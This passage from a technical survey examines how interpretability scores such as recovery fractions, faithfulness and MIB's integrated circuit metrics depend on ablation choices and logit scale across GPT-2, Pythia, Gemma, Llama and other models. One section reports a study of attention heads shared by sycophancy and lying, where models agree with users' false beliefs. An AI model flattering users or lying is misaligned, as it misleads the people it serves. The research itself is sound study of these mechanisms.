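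The recovered share of the logit difference also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. GPT-2 small has a group of heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name, and Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of this group in corrupted runs. This recovered all of the logit difference (1.04) when the corruption swapped names, but only 0.49 when it added random noise. The later heads, which copy a name to the output, normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. A swap keeps this pattern but reverses the names. After noise, the later heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), and restoring the earlier heads did not repair this. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, and they recommend swapping words where possible.

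Recovery scores also depend on how many layers are patched together. In GPT-2 XL, with noise corruption and probability as the metric, patching five MLP layers at once gave a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of the effects from patching each layer separately. A five-layer window isn't a comparable intervention in the two models, because it covers about a tenth of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers but almost half of GPT-2 small's 12.

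### The indirect-object circuit

The sentences about John and Mary are the standard test for circuits. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that is supposed to perform a task largely on its own. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described one in GPT-2 small that picks the right name. To test it, they ran normal prompts, left the circuit's heads alone and overwrote the other heads with their average values on prompts with three unrelated names. They then calculated

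score = logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model

and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test with small variations:

- **Nodes or edges.** A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge is the connection from one component to another. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas overwriting an edge changes this for only one of them. Scores were substantially higher with edges.
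- **Replacement values.** Values from a single prompt with unrelated names gave lower scores than averages over many such prompts. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- **Size of the average.** The score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average.
- **Positions.** Ablating at every token, rather than only at the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
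- **Order of names.** Scores were higher when the right name came second in the opening clause ("When John and Mary went") than when it came first.

The median score was well over 100% when the method used edges and specific positions. This result is awkward for Wang and colleagues because they defined their circuit in terms of edges and positions, which makes this method the fairest test of their claim. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger logit advantage over the wrong one than the full model does, so the components outside the circuit must, on balance, reduce that advantage. Some variants also produced scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

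Recovery scores also vary widely between prompts. When node outputs were replaced with averaged values, as in the original test, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

Often no single ablation is correct, because the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose true circuit is known because it was compiled from a program instead of trained. It calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing this edge's values with those from another input of the same length therefore changes nothing, but replacing them with zeros destroys information the model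 uses, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this model because earlier researchers tested them with values from other inputs but judged the results against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, and made all three methods search for edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

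The same choice between zeros and averages arises in GPT-2. Overwriting with zeros tests for everything the model needs to produce the right name, including the information that a name should come next. Overwriting with averages over similar prompts leaves that information intact. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices, so one can't compare their published scores directly.

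### The zero point of faithfulness

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a more explicit score called faithfulness:

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. The score f is 0 when the circuit has the same logit difference as the empty circuit, and 1 when it has the same logit difference as the full model.

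Unlike faithfulness, Wang and colleagues' score is zero when both names are equally likely. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the full model, 1 in the circuit and −2 in the fully ablated model. The circuit scores 1/3, or 33%, on their measure, but its faithfulness is 3/5, or 60%. When the ablation removes all information about the names, the fully ablated model should give them nearly equal logits, so the two scores are nearly equal. The scores differ most when the replacement values come from a prompt whose correct answer is the other name.

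Miller and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of ablation can move the zero point of a recovery score. They tested how often Pythia-2.8B picks the right one of three sports for a famous athlete. With every component set to its average value, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When the components instead took their values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right. A circuit that picks the right sport a third of the time would therefore have a recovery score of about zero under the first ablation and above zero under the second.

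If the replacement values come from the counterfactual prompt, the empty circuit reproduces the corrupted run. Faithfulness is then the recovery fraction computed for the whole circuit instead of a single patch, and a constant logit scale cancels out.

### The benchmark's two integrated scores

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on its size. Mueller and colleagues therefore let each search method rank a model's edges and build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They plot f against k, the proportion of edges in the circuit, and calculate two areas:

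- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is the average of f over all sizes. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so it is the average of |1 − f|. The best value is 0.

A method gets a high performance ratio by finding the edges that help the right answer and leaving out those that hurt it. The ratio has no upper limit. To get a low distance, a method has to find both kinds of edges, because overshooting the full model increases the distance as much as falling short by the same amount. If f were 2 at every size, the ratio would be 2, twice that of the full model, but the distance would be 1, the same as for circuits that recover nothing. Mueller and colleagues therefore select the edges with the most positive effects for the ratio and those with the largest effects in either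 direction for the distance.

The table shows results for sentences about John and Mary. The first two columns of scores come from a form of attribution patching that averages the rate of change over several points between the two inputs. The last two come from the simpler form, which uses only one point. The search for edges used either counterfactual or average values, but all the final tests overwrote the unselected edges with counterfactual values.

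| Model | Performance ratio | Circuit-model distance | Distance, simpler search, counterfactual values | Distance, simpler search, average values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.63 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Gemma has the best performance ratio of the four models and, by a small margin, the worst distance. Its ratio of 3.20 means that, on average, the circuits moved the logit difference over three times as far from the fully ablated model's value as the full model does. It doesn't mean that Gemma's mechanism is three times as strong or as easy to isolate. The last two columns show a more serious problem for comparisons, because most of the apparent difference in distance between GPT-2 and Llama came from the choice of values used in the search. GPT-2's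 distance is 0.25 higher than Llama's with average values, but only 0.02 higher with counterfactual values.

Mueller and colleagues designed these scores to compare search methods within a model. They point out that the best and worst possible values are hard to anticipate in a realistic network and may differ between models and tasks. Their leaderboard therefore passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, before averaging. Gemma's ratio of 3.20 becomes 0.96, and GPT-2's 1.85 becomes 0.86. The sigmoid prevents one extreme score from dominating the average, but it doesn't put the two models on a common scale.

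Random circuits, which mark the lower end of the scale, had ratios of 0.25 to 0.32 in every model and task, mostly because of the circuit sizes chosen. The circuit with all the edges always has an f of 1, and the next smaller one has half of them. Even if f is 0 up to that point, the straight line from 0 to 1 across the remaining half of the axis adds an area of 0.25. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the axis, so two models can have similar scores even if 1% of the edges is enough in one and far too few in the other. A researcher interested in small circuits should compare f at particular sizes, bearing in mind that 1% of Llama's edges is a far larger number than 1% of GPT-2's.

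*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition later that year in which three teams submitted new search methods for the same models. One team filtered out edges that seemed to help the right answer in one sample of prompts and hurt it in another. Its performance ratios were 1.89 for GPT-2, 1.71 for Qwen, 3.01 for Gemma and 2.39 for Llama. Gemma's ratio therefore remains unusually high under a second method, although that method starts from the same kind of attribution scores. Another team combined several methods and raised GPT-2's ratio from about 1.9 to 2.43. Since the model had not changed, a performance ratio partly measures how good the available search methods are.

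### Garden-path scores of 0.20 and 3.48

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report scores much further from 1. They studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the politician signed the bill, but if "was" follows, "the bill" begins a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" can end with a full stop or continue with "was". They had 24 sentences of each type.

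They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state into thousands of features, to find the features in Pythia-70m that influence this choice. The circuit for the comma sentences had 65 features, and the circuit for the full-stop sentences had 155. To calculate faithfulness, they set every feature outside the circuit to zero, except those in the earliest layers. The comma circuit scored 3.48, and the full-stop circuit scored 0.20.

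The low score means that the circuit reproduces about a fifth of the full model's movement away from the zero point, so it leaves out most of the relevant features. Hanna and Mueller note that earlier feature circuits for subject-verb agreement had similar scores. The high score does not mean that the comma circuit is more complete. Hanna and Mueller think that it misses many features that favour the comma, and so lacks much of what balances the preference in the full model. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score approached 1 slowly and unsteadily, and got close only with many hundreds of features.

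In Gemma-2-2B, the comma circuit scored 0.23 and the full-stop circuit 0.07. The comma scores of 3.48 in Pythia and 0.23 in Gemma don't show that the two models process the comma sentences differently, because the method also differed. To keep the circuits small enough to label by hand, Hanna and Mueller used a threshold of 0.12 in Gemma and 0.10 in Pythia. They kept all features from the first three layers in Gemma, but only those from the token vectors and the first layer in Pythia. The autoencoders had 16,384 features in Gemma and 32,768 in Pythia. In both models, they selected features by their effect on a difference in probabilities but scored the circuits by logit difference. A fixed probability threshold can select different features in two models simply because one gives less probability to the two tokens.

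### The ratio of means and the mean of ratios

Another, simpler explanation for the score of 3.48 may be that Hanna and Mueller calculated faithfulness for each sentence and then averaged the results. As with the recovery fraction, one sentence with a tiny denominator can dominate such an average. The table shows how large this effect is in three invented examples. The model has little reason to prefer "are" to "is" after the third opening because "sheep" can be singular or plural.

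| Opening | Full model minus ablated model | Circuit minus ablated model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys on the cabinet" | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| "The books on the shelf" | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| "The sheep in the field" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.00 |

The mean of the ratios in the last column is 2.18, which suggests a circuit that greatly overshoots the full model. Dividing the average circuit effect by the full model's average effect gives 7.5/9.1 = 0.82, close to the result for the two clear sentences. The third sentence has no clear answer. If the full model's effect on it were −0.1 log odds instead of 0.1, the mean of ratios would fall from 2.18 to −1.15, while the ratio of means would only rise from 0.82 to 0.84.

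The averaging method changes recovery scores on real data too. Wang and colleagues' 87% is a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they instead averaged the ratios for individual prompts, a few of which were in the tens of thousands of percent.

Because there are only 24 comma sentences, one of them could account for Hanna and Mueller's result. If 23 sentences had a ratio of 0.5 and one had a ratio of 72, the average would be 3.48. A circuit effect of 3.6 divided by a denominator of 0.05 would give that 72. The score's gradual approach to 1 doesn't rule this out, because every sentence's ratio reaches 1 once the circuit includes all the features. The ratio of means, or the 24 separate ratios, would show whether one sentence is responsible.

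The ratio of means is the safer summary, but it can hide large errors that cancel. For example, it can be 1 even if a circuit overshoots on half the prompts and recovers nothing on the other half. It is therefore best reported with the median and quartiles of the individual ratios. Excluding models whose average total effect is near zero doesn't replace this check, because a model with a large average can still have a few prompts with tiny denominators.

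### Choices that must match between models

Before comparing recovery scores between models, a researcher should make the following choices identical in all of them:

- The prompts and their counterfactuals, with the same mix of templates. Even new questions of the same kind can matter. On difficult science questions, Mueller and colleagues report a performance ratio for Llama of 0.98 on one test set and 0.31 on another, although the distance was 0.22 on both.
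- The output measure, both for finding components and for scoring them.
- The direction of patching and the replacement values. If these are averages, they should come from the same number of prompts of the same kind.
- The unit of intervention, such as heads or edges, and the token positions at which it applies.
- The zero point of the score and the way of averaging over prompts.
- The rule that determines a circuit's size, including any layers that the researcher always keeps.

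Differences between the prompts used for each model can be hard to notice. *A Implies B* (2024) compares how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B solve short logic problems, using a scaled logit difference on which values near 1 indicate strong effects. It finds heads in Gemma-2-27B that respond to the words "and" and "or", but such heads seem to have no strong role in Gemma-2-9B. But it tested the two smaller models only on problems with "or", because they were less accurate with "and". The prompts may explain part of this difference, since heads that distinguish the two words are less useful when every problem contains the same one.

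Some choices can't be the same for every model. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 split a number into digits, whereas GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 treat the short numbers in the benchmark's arithmetic problems as single tokens. Mueller and colleagues therefore didn't search for arithmetic circuits in Gemma and Qwen. Models also differ in their number of layers, so a researcher has to decide whether to patch the same number of layers in each or the same proportion. She can run every model under each reasonable option. If the difference between the models keeps its sign and roughly its size, the choice is unlikely to have produced it.

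## Studies that compare raw logit changes between models

Some studies compare raw logit changes between models without dividing them by anything. In one study from 2026, larger models respond less to some distracting contexts and more to others, and a difference in logit scale can't explain these opposite trends. In another from the same year, silencing a few attention heads shifts some models' answers far more than others', but the ranking of the models depends on what the shifts are divided by.

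### Contextual entrainment in Cerebras-GPT and Pythia

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random word. They call this contextual entrainment. For example, if "The capital of France is Paris" comes before "The capital of Germany is", the logit of the distractor "Paris" rises, although the correct token is "Berlin".

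In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this rise in six Pythia models and in the Cerebras-GPT family, which has seven models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They changed the prompt rather than an internal state, but comparing results between models raises the same problem of different logit scales. Their contexts included related facts such as the one about Paris, irrelevant facts ("Dolphins are mammals"), random words ("Telescope") and false answers to the question itself ("The capital of Germany is Munich"). The table gives the average rise in each token's logit in Pythia.

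| Parameters | Distractor, related context | Distractor, random context | Ratio | Correct token, related context | Correct token, random context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 4.78 | 1.68 | 2.8 | 3.32 | 0.29 |
| 1B | 4.30 | 1.66 | 2.6 | 3.37 | 0.30 |
| 1.4B | 4.27 | 1.91 | 2.2 | 3.85 | 0.38 |
| 2.8B | 4.21 | 2.25 | 1.9 | 2.90 | 0.37 |
| 6.9B | 3.40 | 2.36 | 1.4 | 3.16 | 0.45 |
| 12B | 3.69 | 2.78 | 1.3 | 2.83 | 0.36 |

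In larger models, the distractor gains less when the context is related and more when it is random. Cerebras-GPT shows the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens.

### What one scale factor can explain

The rise is 0.77 times as large in the 12-billion-parameter model as in the 410-million-parameter model with related context, and 1.65 times as large with random context. If the models differed only in logit scale, both rises would have changed by the same factor. Because the factors differ, at least one of the underlying effects must differ between the models.

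The scale factor cancels out in the ratio of the two rises. This ratio falls at every step, from 2.8 to 1.3. In Cerebras-GPT it also falls at every step, from 8.6 to 2.0. Both comparisons assume that a model has the same logit scale after both kinds of context, which may not hold if a random word makes the model less confident in general.

However, the ratio doesn't show which effect changed. If the larger Pythia model's logits were 1.65 times as widely spread, then relative to that spread, the effect of random context would be the same in both models and the effect of related context would have fallen by more than half. Such a large difference seems unlikely. The logit slope that Narashiman and colleagues measured is only 3% steeper in Pythia-1b than in Pythia-410m, but they didn't test any Pythia model larger than Pythia-1b.

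### Common offsets and the correct token

A context can also change the common offset, and the rise in a single token's logit includes this change. Dividing one rise by another doesn't remove it, but subtracting the correct token's change from the distractor's does, because the result is a change in log odds. The figures that Niu and colleagues report for random context show how much this can matter:

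| Model | Distractor's logit | Correct token's logit | Log odds of distractor over correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | +1.44 | −0.37 | +1.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | +1.89 | −2.18 | +4.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | +3.91 | −1.10 | +5.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.01 | −1.17 | +5.18 |

Llama 2 7B resembles GPT-2 XL when judged by the distractor's logit, but is much closer to the other Llama models when judged by the log odds. An offset is probably part of the reason. If the correct token's logit had fallen by 2.18 and the other logits had not changed, a probability of 0.40 would have dropped to about 0.07, but the average probability fell only from 0.40 to 0.32. These averages don't prove that there was an offset, because prompts on which the model was almost certain would have lost little probability even without one.

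The offset does not affect average probabilities, but using them can change how the models rank. With irrelevant context, the distractor's logit rises slightly more in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-2 XL (4.92 against 4.59), but its average probability rises less than half as much (0.0024 against 0.0052).

An offset would raise the logits of the correct token and the distractor equally, so in Pythia the correct token's logit can be used to test whether an offset produced the trends. With random context, that logit rises by 0.29 to 0.45 at every model size. The distractor's rise is 1.10 larger in the largest model than in the smallest, but the correct token's is only 0.07 larger. An offset can therefore explain the growth in the distractor's rise only if the context also made the correct token less likely by almost exactly the same amount.

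With related context, the correct token's logit rises by about 3, nearly as much as the distractor's. This could be an offset, but the context may also make both tokens more likely by showing what kind of answer the prompt calls for. Niu and colleagues found that related context raised the correct token's average probability in all five models they tested. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but switched to "Spanish" after a sentence about Russian. At least some of the logit rise therefore probably reflects a higher probability, not just an offset.

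This question does not arise for the log odds of the distractor over the correct token. The table shows how much the context raises these log odds in the smallest and largest models.

| | Related context | Random context |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, 111M and 13B | 5.71 and 0.55 | 0.73 and 2.18 |
| Pythia, 410M and 12B, from the two tokens' separate changes | 1.46 and 0.86 | 1.39 and 2.42 |
| Pythia, 410M and 12B, from the reported combined change | 2.41 and 0.74 | 1.44 and 2.13 |

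Pythia has two rows because Kukreja and colleagues' figures for it don't agree. They define the combined change as the correct token's change minus the distractor's. Their Cerebras-GPT figures fit this definition, apart from rounding, but their Pythia figures don't. For false answers in the largest Pythia model, the correct token gains 1.28 more than the distractor according to the separate changes, but 0.77 less according to the combined change.

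The opposite trends appear in all three rows, so an offset didn't create them. The evidence is better for Cerebras-GPT than for Pythia, because the effect of related context in Pythia, when calculated from the separate changes, varies between 0.24 and 1.46 from one size to the next, with no steady decline.

Related context raises the distractor's logit more than random context does at every size in both families. But in the largest models, random context shifts the log odds further towards the distractor, because related context also raises the correct token's logit. Comparing only the distractor's logits would therefore mislead a researcher who wants to know which context puts the correct answer at a greater disadvantage.

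Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, avoid the offset by using log-probabilities. They put a sentence in the prompt and measure how much more likely the model becomes to repeat it, averaged over the sentence's tokens. With opinion statements, this increase falls from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. With false statements, it grows slightly with model size, whereas Kukreja and colleagues found their steepest decline with false answers. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because repeating a whole sentence is a different task from choosing the next token.

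However, log-probabilities have less room to rise when a model already gives the sentence a fairly high probability. If larger models start from higher log-probabilities, this could explain part of the decline in Qwen3.

### Growth in step with the model's own preference

Irrelevant context raises the log odds of the distractor over the correct token by 2.97 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and by 4.44 in the largest. But the log odds of the correct token over the distractor without any context also grow, from 6.30 to 10.40, so the context removes 47% of the preference in the smallest model and 43% in the largest. In Pythia, it removes about 20% in both the smallest and largest models. A larger logit scale alone would produce this pattern, and so would better knowledge of the facts. The larger raw change is therefore poor evidence that larger models have a stronger mechanism for copying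 irrelevant facts.

The result for random words is more robust, at least in Cerebras-GPT, where the share of the preference removed rises from 12% to 21%. The figures for Pythia are inconsistent, and show a rise either from 17% to 19% or from 16% to 21%.

A larger raw effect also does not make the distractor more likely to replace the correct answer. After a random word, the correct token's logit still exceeds the distractor's by an average of 5.54 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 8.24 in the largest, or odds of about 250 to 1 and 3,800 to 1. When Kukreja and colleagues describe the largest models as twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens, they are describing the rise in the distractor's logit, not how often the model would choose the distractor over the correct answer.

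### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In the test prompts, the user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differs between prompts with a wrong answer and prompts with a right one, then repeated the ranking with plain true and false statements to study lying. Many heads were near the top of both lists. Gemma-2-2B had 13 such heads, and setting their output to zero raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%.

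Zeroing any group of heads might change the answer, so Pandey compared the shared heads with two kinds of random control. The count-matched control has the same number of heads. The norm-matched control also matches the norms of their output matrices, because a head with large output weights can move the logits a lot regardless of the information it carries. The table shows how much zeroing the heads shifts the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing. It includes Mixtral-8x7B, a Mistral AI model that routes each token through only some of its parameters.

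| Model | Shared heads | Shift, shared heads | Shift, norm-matched heads | Ratio | Shift, count-matched heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 208 | +3.91 | +0.61 | 6.4 | +0.22 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 of 1,024 | +0.45 | +0.31 | 1.5 | +0.01 | about 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 1,152 | −1.64 | −0.01 | 117 | −0.15 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 of 1,024 | +8.47 | +2.98 | 2.8 | +0.73 | 12 |

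Pandey calls this experiment patching in the text, but the caption defines each shift as the zeroed run minus the baseline. The caption fits his other results, in which zeroing the shared heads made Gemma-2-2B agree more often and Qwen3 less often.

Mixtral has by far the largest raw shift, but Qwen3 has the largest ratio to the norm-matched control. Dividing by the count-matched control instead moves Mistral from last to first and Qwen3 from first to last. Both rankings use the same shared heads and effects, so the reversal comes only from the choice of control.

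### The ratio to a random control

Dividing by the effect of a random control cancels the logit scale, but the ratio is unstable because a good control should have almost no effect. Qwen3's ratio of 117 implies a control shift of about −0.014 before rounding. With the same effect from the shared heads, a control shift of −0.10 would have given a ratio of 16, and a shift of +0.014 would have given −117.

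Pandey gives no confidence intervals for these shifts, and rounding may also affect them. He ran the models in bfloat16, which represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If Qwen3's logits for the two answers are in that range, a rounding difference of one step on one prompt in nine could produce an average shift of −0.014.

A control's average shift can also be near zero because large effects cancel. For example, if one random set of heads raises the logit difference by 1 and another lowers it by 1, their average is 0. This would make the ratio infinite, even though random heads clearly matter in this model.

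The ratio measures how much the shared heads stand out from random heads, so even a precise value wouldn't show how much of a preference the shared heads carry. Suppose the shared heads carry 40% of the total effect in each of two models, while random heads carry 4% in one and 0.4% in the other. The ratios are 10 and 100, although the shared heads carry the same fraction of the effect in both models.

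Such ratios can vary widely within one model. Pandey used path patching to compare paths from shared heads with paths from other heads by how much of the gap between corrupted and clean runs they restore. In Llama-3.3-70B, the ratio between the two was 6 when the model had been told to lie and 2,248 (95% interval 1,252 to 4,832) for sycophancy.

Ratios to a random control would be just as unstable in Liu and Chu's experiments. They disabled 2 to 4% of the attention heads in six models, which reduced the tendency to repeat a sentence by between 0.55 and 1.16 in average log-probability. Disabling random sets of heads of the same size changed it by between −0.03 and +0.01. Dividing the reductions by these control changes would give values from about 30 to over 100, a negative value for one Llama model and no usable value for another. But the reductions range only from 31 to 58% of the original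 tendency.

A random control is more useful for testing whether an effect is specific to the chosen heads. A researcher can draw many random sets, subtract their average effect from that of the chosen heads, and divide by the standard deviation across the random sets. The logit scale still cancels, and the denominator no longer becomes zero when random sets have effects in opposite directions. The result measures how unusual the chosen heads are, but not their share of the preference. Measuring that share requires a large reference effect, such as the total effect T that Tanyel and Ayvaz use as their unit.

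### Signs, orderings and sizes

Some of Pandey's comparisons need no normalizer, because a difference in logit scale can't reverse the sign of a shift. Qwen3's negative shift is therefore a real difference from the other three models in the table. Qwen3 agreed with the user every time before the intervention, so its agreement rate couldn't rise, but that limit doesn't explain why its logit difference also fell. The same kind of head may detect errors in all these models, but zeroing these heads doesn't make every model more sycophantic.

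A model's logit scale also doesn't affect the order of two effects within that model. In all four models, and in the two others that Pandey tested, the shared heads shifted the logit difference more than the norm-matched heads did. But for Mistral, the gap between 0.45 and 0.31 is small enough that the order is uncertain without confidence intervals.

The sizes of raw shifts in different models are much harder to interpret. In Llama-3.3-70B, zeroing the shared heads shifted the logit difference by 4.60, ten times as much as in Mistral. But when Pandey patched clean values into the shared heads, the patch restored 13.2% of the gap between corrupted and clean runs in Llama and 19.4% in Mistral. Both results could be right, since zeroing and patching are different interventions, but the tenfold difference doesn't show that the heads play a larger role in Llama.

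Logit scale alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, since the slopes that Narashiman and colleagues measured differed by at most 20% between models. Models can also differ in how far the user's wrong answer moves the logit difference before any heads are zeroed, which a raw shift does not measure. In Gemma-2-2B, the final logit cap may also have compressed the shift. Zeroing removed 6% of that model's heads, compared with about 2% in the other models in the table.

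A similar problem affects Kukreja and colleagues' claim that the largest Cerebras-GPT model is four times as resistant to false answers as the smallest. The distractor's logit rises by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest, a ratio of 4.2. The ratio is 6.1 when the change is measured in log odds against the correct token. If the largest model's logits were 20% more widely spread, correcting for this would increase the ratios to 5.1 and 7.3. The decline in this family is too large for any plausible difference in scale to explain, but the factor of four is not a reliable measure of it.

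## Studies that divide by a reference effect

Researchers can divide each effect by a larger quantity measured in the same model to separate a mechanism's role from the model's logit scale and the strength of the model's preferences. Of three recent studies, one divides by the effect of restoring the correct hidden state in many layers, one by the variation between test sentences, and one by the total effect T. The choice of divisor determines what the result means, and in some cases it guarantees a value close to 1 in every model.

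### The all-layer patch

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether a steering vector works by recreating the hidden state that a model produces when it does a task normally. Each prompt contains ten examples and a query. For translation into Spanish, a correct prompt pairs "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". A shuffled prompt pairs the same words wrongly, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The steering vector is the average of the outputs of a few attention heads over 45 correct prompts. The researchers added it to the hidden state at the last token of a shuffled prompt and measured the change in the log odds of the right answer over a fixed wrong one.

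They expressed each result as a share of a reference effect:

E = average change in log odds from the intervention / average change from the all-layer patch

The all-layer patch replaces the hidden state at the last token of the shuffled prompt with the state from the correct prompt. It does this at the steered layer and after every remaining layer.

The study used one task per model, with 64 new prompts each. Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish. The table gives E, with 95% intervals for the steering vector.

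| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| All-layer patch | 1 (4.41 log odds) | 1 (2.64 log odds) |
| Steering vector | 0.54 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.82 (0.60 to 1.08) |
| Correct state at the steered layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector for another task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
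| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The steering vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' hidden states at that layer. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that length, they had almost no effect. Copying in the correct state at that layer alone also had almost no effect. So in both models, the vector does not work by recreating the natural state at the steered layer. This conclusion is fairly safe because it relies only on comparisons within each model.

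The comparison between the two models is much weaker. Steering produces a larger share of the reference effect in Llama (82%) than in Qwen (54%), but multiplying by the reference effects gives a slightly smaller raw change in Llama (about 2.2 log odds, compared with 2.4). If we treat the two samples as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in shares runs from about −0.02 to 0.58, so even its sign is uncertain. The shares could also differ because the models did different tasks, or because Shih and colleagues chose the task, layer and strength in each model based on where steering worked well.

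The last two rows show that the steering vector for another task works at least as well as the right one in Qwen but does nothing in Llama. Neither the shares nor the raw changes reveal this difference, and the row for the steering vector alone would suggest that the two models respond to steering in much the same way.

### How close the all-layer patch comes to T

For the first token of the answer, the all-layer patch has exactly the same effect, T, as replacing the whole shuffled prompt with the correct one, because its last step overwrites the final hidden state and the patches in earlier layers make no difference to this token. The all-layer patch made the right answer more probable on all 64 prompts in both models, which mostly shows that the models can do the task when the examples are correct.

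The patches in earlier layers affect only the later tokens of the answer. When the model predicts those tokens, it can attend to both the patched states and the rest of the shuffled prompt, which the patches leave unchanged. Shih and colleagues score complete answers, including the end-of-text token, so their reference can differ from T. They also point out that their reference is not an upper bound.

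The logit scale does not cancel exactly when a study scores complete answers. After the first token where the two answers differ, their contexts also differ, so the softmax denominators no longer cancel. Doubling every logit would therefore not exactly double the log odds between the answers, and E would change slightly. A researcher who wants the scale to cancel exactly can score only the first token where the answers differ.

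Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that similar behavioural effects can come from quite different internal changes, even within one model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. Editing the model's internal record of the state changed its next step as intended in 80% of test cases, and adding a steering vector did so in 64%. But the two changes to the hidden state had a cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. At most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the small subspace that held the record.

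### Standardized effects

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, divide by a standard deviation instead of a reference effect. They searched 16 models, each with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, for directions in the hidden state that separate true statements from other statements. The statements are about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

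For "The city of Riga is in Latvia", they changed the hidden state at the last token before "Latvia". They pushed it along the direction in one run and the opposite way in another. The length of a push was one or three times the standard deviation of the direction's scores on other statements, which makes the pushes more comparable between models. In each run, they recorded the change in the log-probability of the right answer and of a random answer of the same length. The effect is

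β = (right answer, forward push − right answer, backward push) − (random answer, forward push − random answer, backward push)

where each term is an average over statements. If both answers are single tokens, β is the difference that the direction of the push makes to the log odds of the right answer over the random one, so it still depends on the logit scale.

To compare models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take the absolute value of β / s. Here s is the residual standard deviation, which measures how far the changes for individual statements typically lie from the average change for the same push and the same kind of answer. It differs from the standard deviation of the logits over the vocabulary, which measures the logit scale.

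Suppose that in two models a forward push raises the log-probability of the right answer by 1 on average, a backward push lowers it by 1, and neither push changes the average log-probability of random answers. Then β is 2 in both models. If the changes for individual statements typically differ from their averages by 2 in one model and by 5 in the other, the standardized effects are 1.0 and 0.4, even though the push moves the average log odds equally far in both models.

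The extra noise may be unrelated to truthfulness. It could come from a mixture of easy and hard statements, or from random answers whose tiny probabilities change erratically. Testing more statements would not solve the problem, because a larger sample makes the estimate of s more precise but does not reduce s. Using statements that are more alike could reduce s and so raise the score without any change in the model. The standardized effect helps show how consistently an intervention works across statements, but not what share of the model's preference the direction carries.

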